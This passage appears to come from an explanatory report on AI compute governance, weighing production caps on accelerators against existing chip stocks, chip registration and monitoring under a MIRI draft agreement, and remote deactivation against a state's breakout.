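A state that already has a million accelerators can seize them on the first day, without waiting for its fabs to make more. Another 100,000 would add only 10 percent, and the example fab would need 7 to 7.5 months to make another million. For such a state, rules on production mainly limit how much its stock can grow.

Part of the reply is that accelerators age. If production and working life stay constant, the stock eventually settles at:

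stock = yearly production × working life

If a cap allowed 1.2 million accelerators a year worldwide and each lasted five years, the stock would fall from today's 20.2 million to 6 million. But owners now replace accelerators partly because better ones are available, and under a cap they would have reason to keep old ones running. If each lasted ten years, the stock would fall only to 12 million.

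The objection also gets stronger the longer governments wait. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They say the value of a moratorium depends on how soon it begins.

Governments can also monitor existing chips. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. Members would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 H100s to be easy to find, and think sites with 10,000 would probably be easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be very hard to find.

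Remote checks on a chip's location could supplement inspections, but according to MIRI they still need better protection against tampering. Monitoring also doesn't stop a state from expelling the inspectors and using the chips. To prevent that, other states would need a way to disable the chips. The draft allows for remote deactivation, but Scher and colleagues think secure mechanisms built into chips may need another two to five years of development.

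If other states could disable the declared stock of accelerators on the first day of a breakout, the state breaking out would depend on hidden chips and new production, so rules that made its fabs take months longer would be valuable. Without that ability, rules on fabs give no warning against a state that already has enough accelerators for its purpose.
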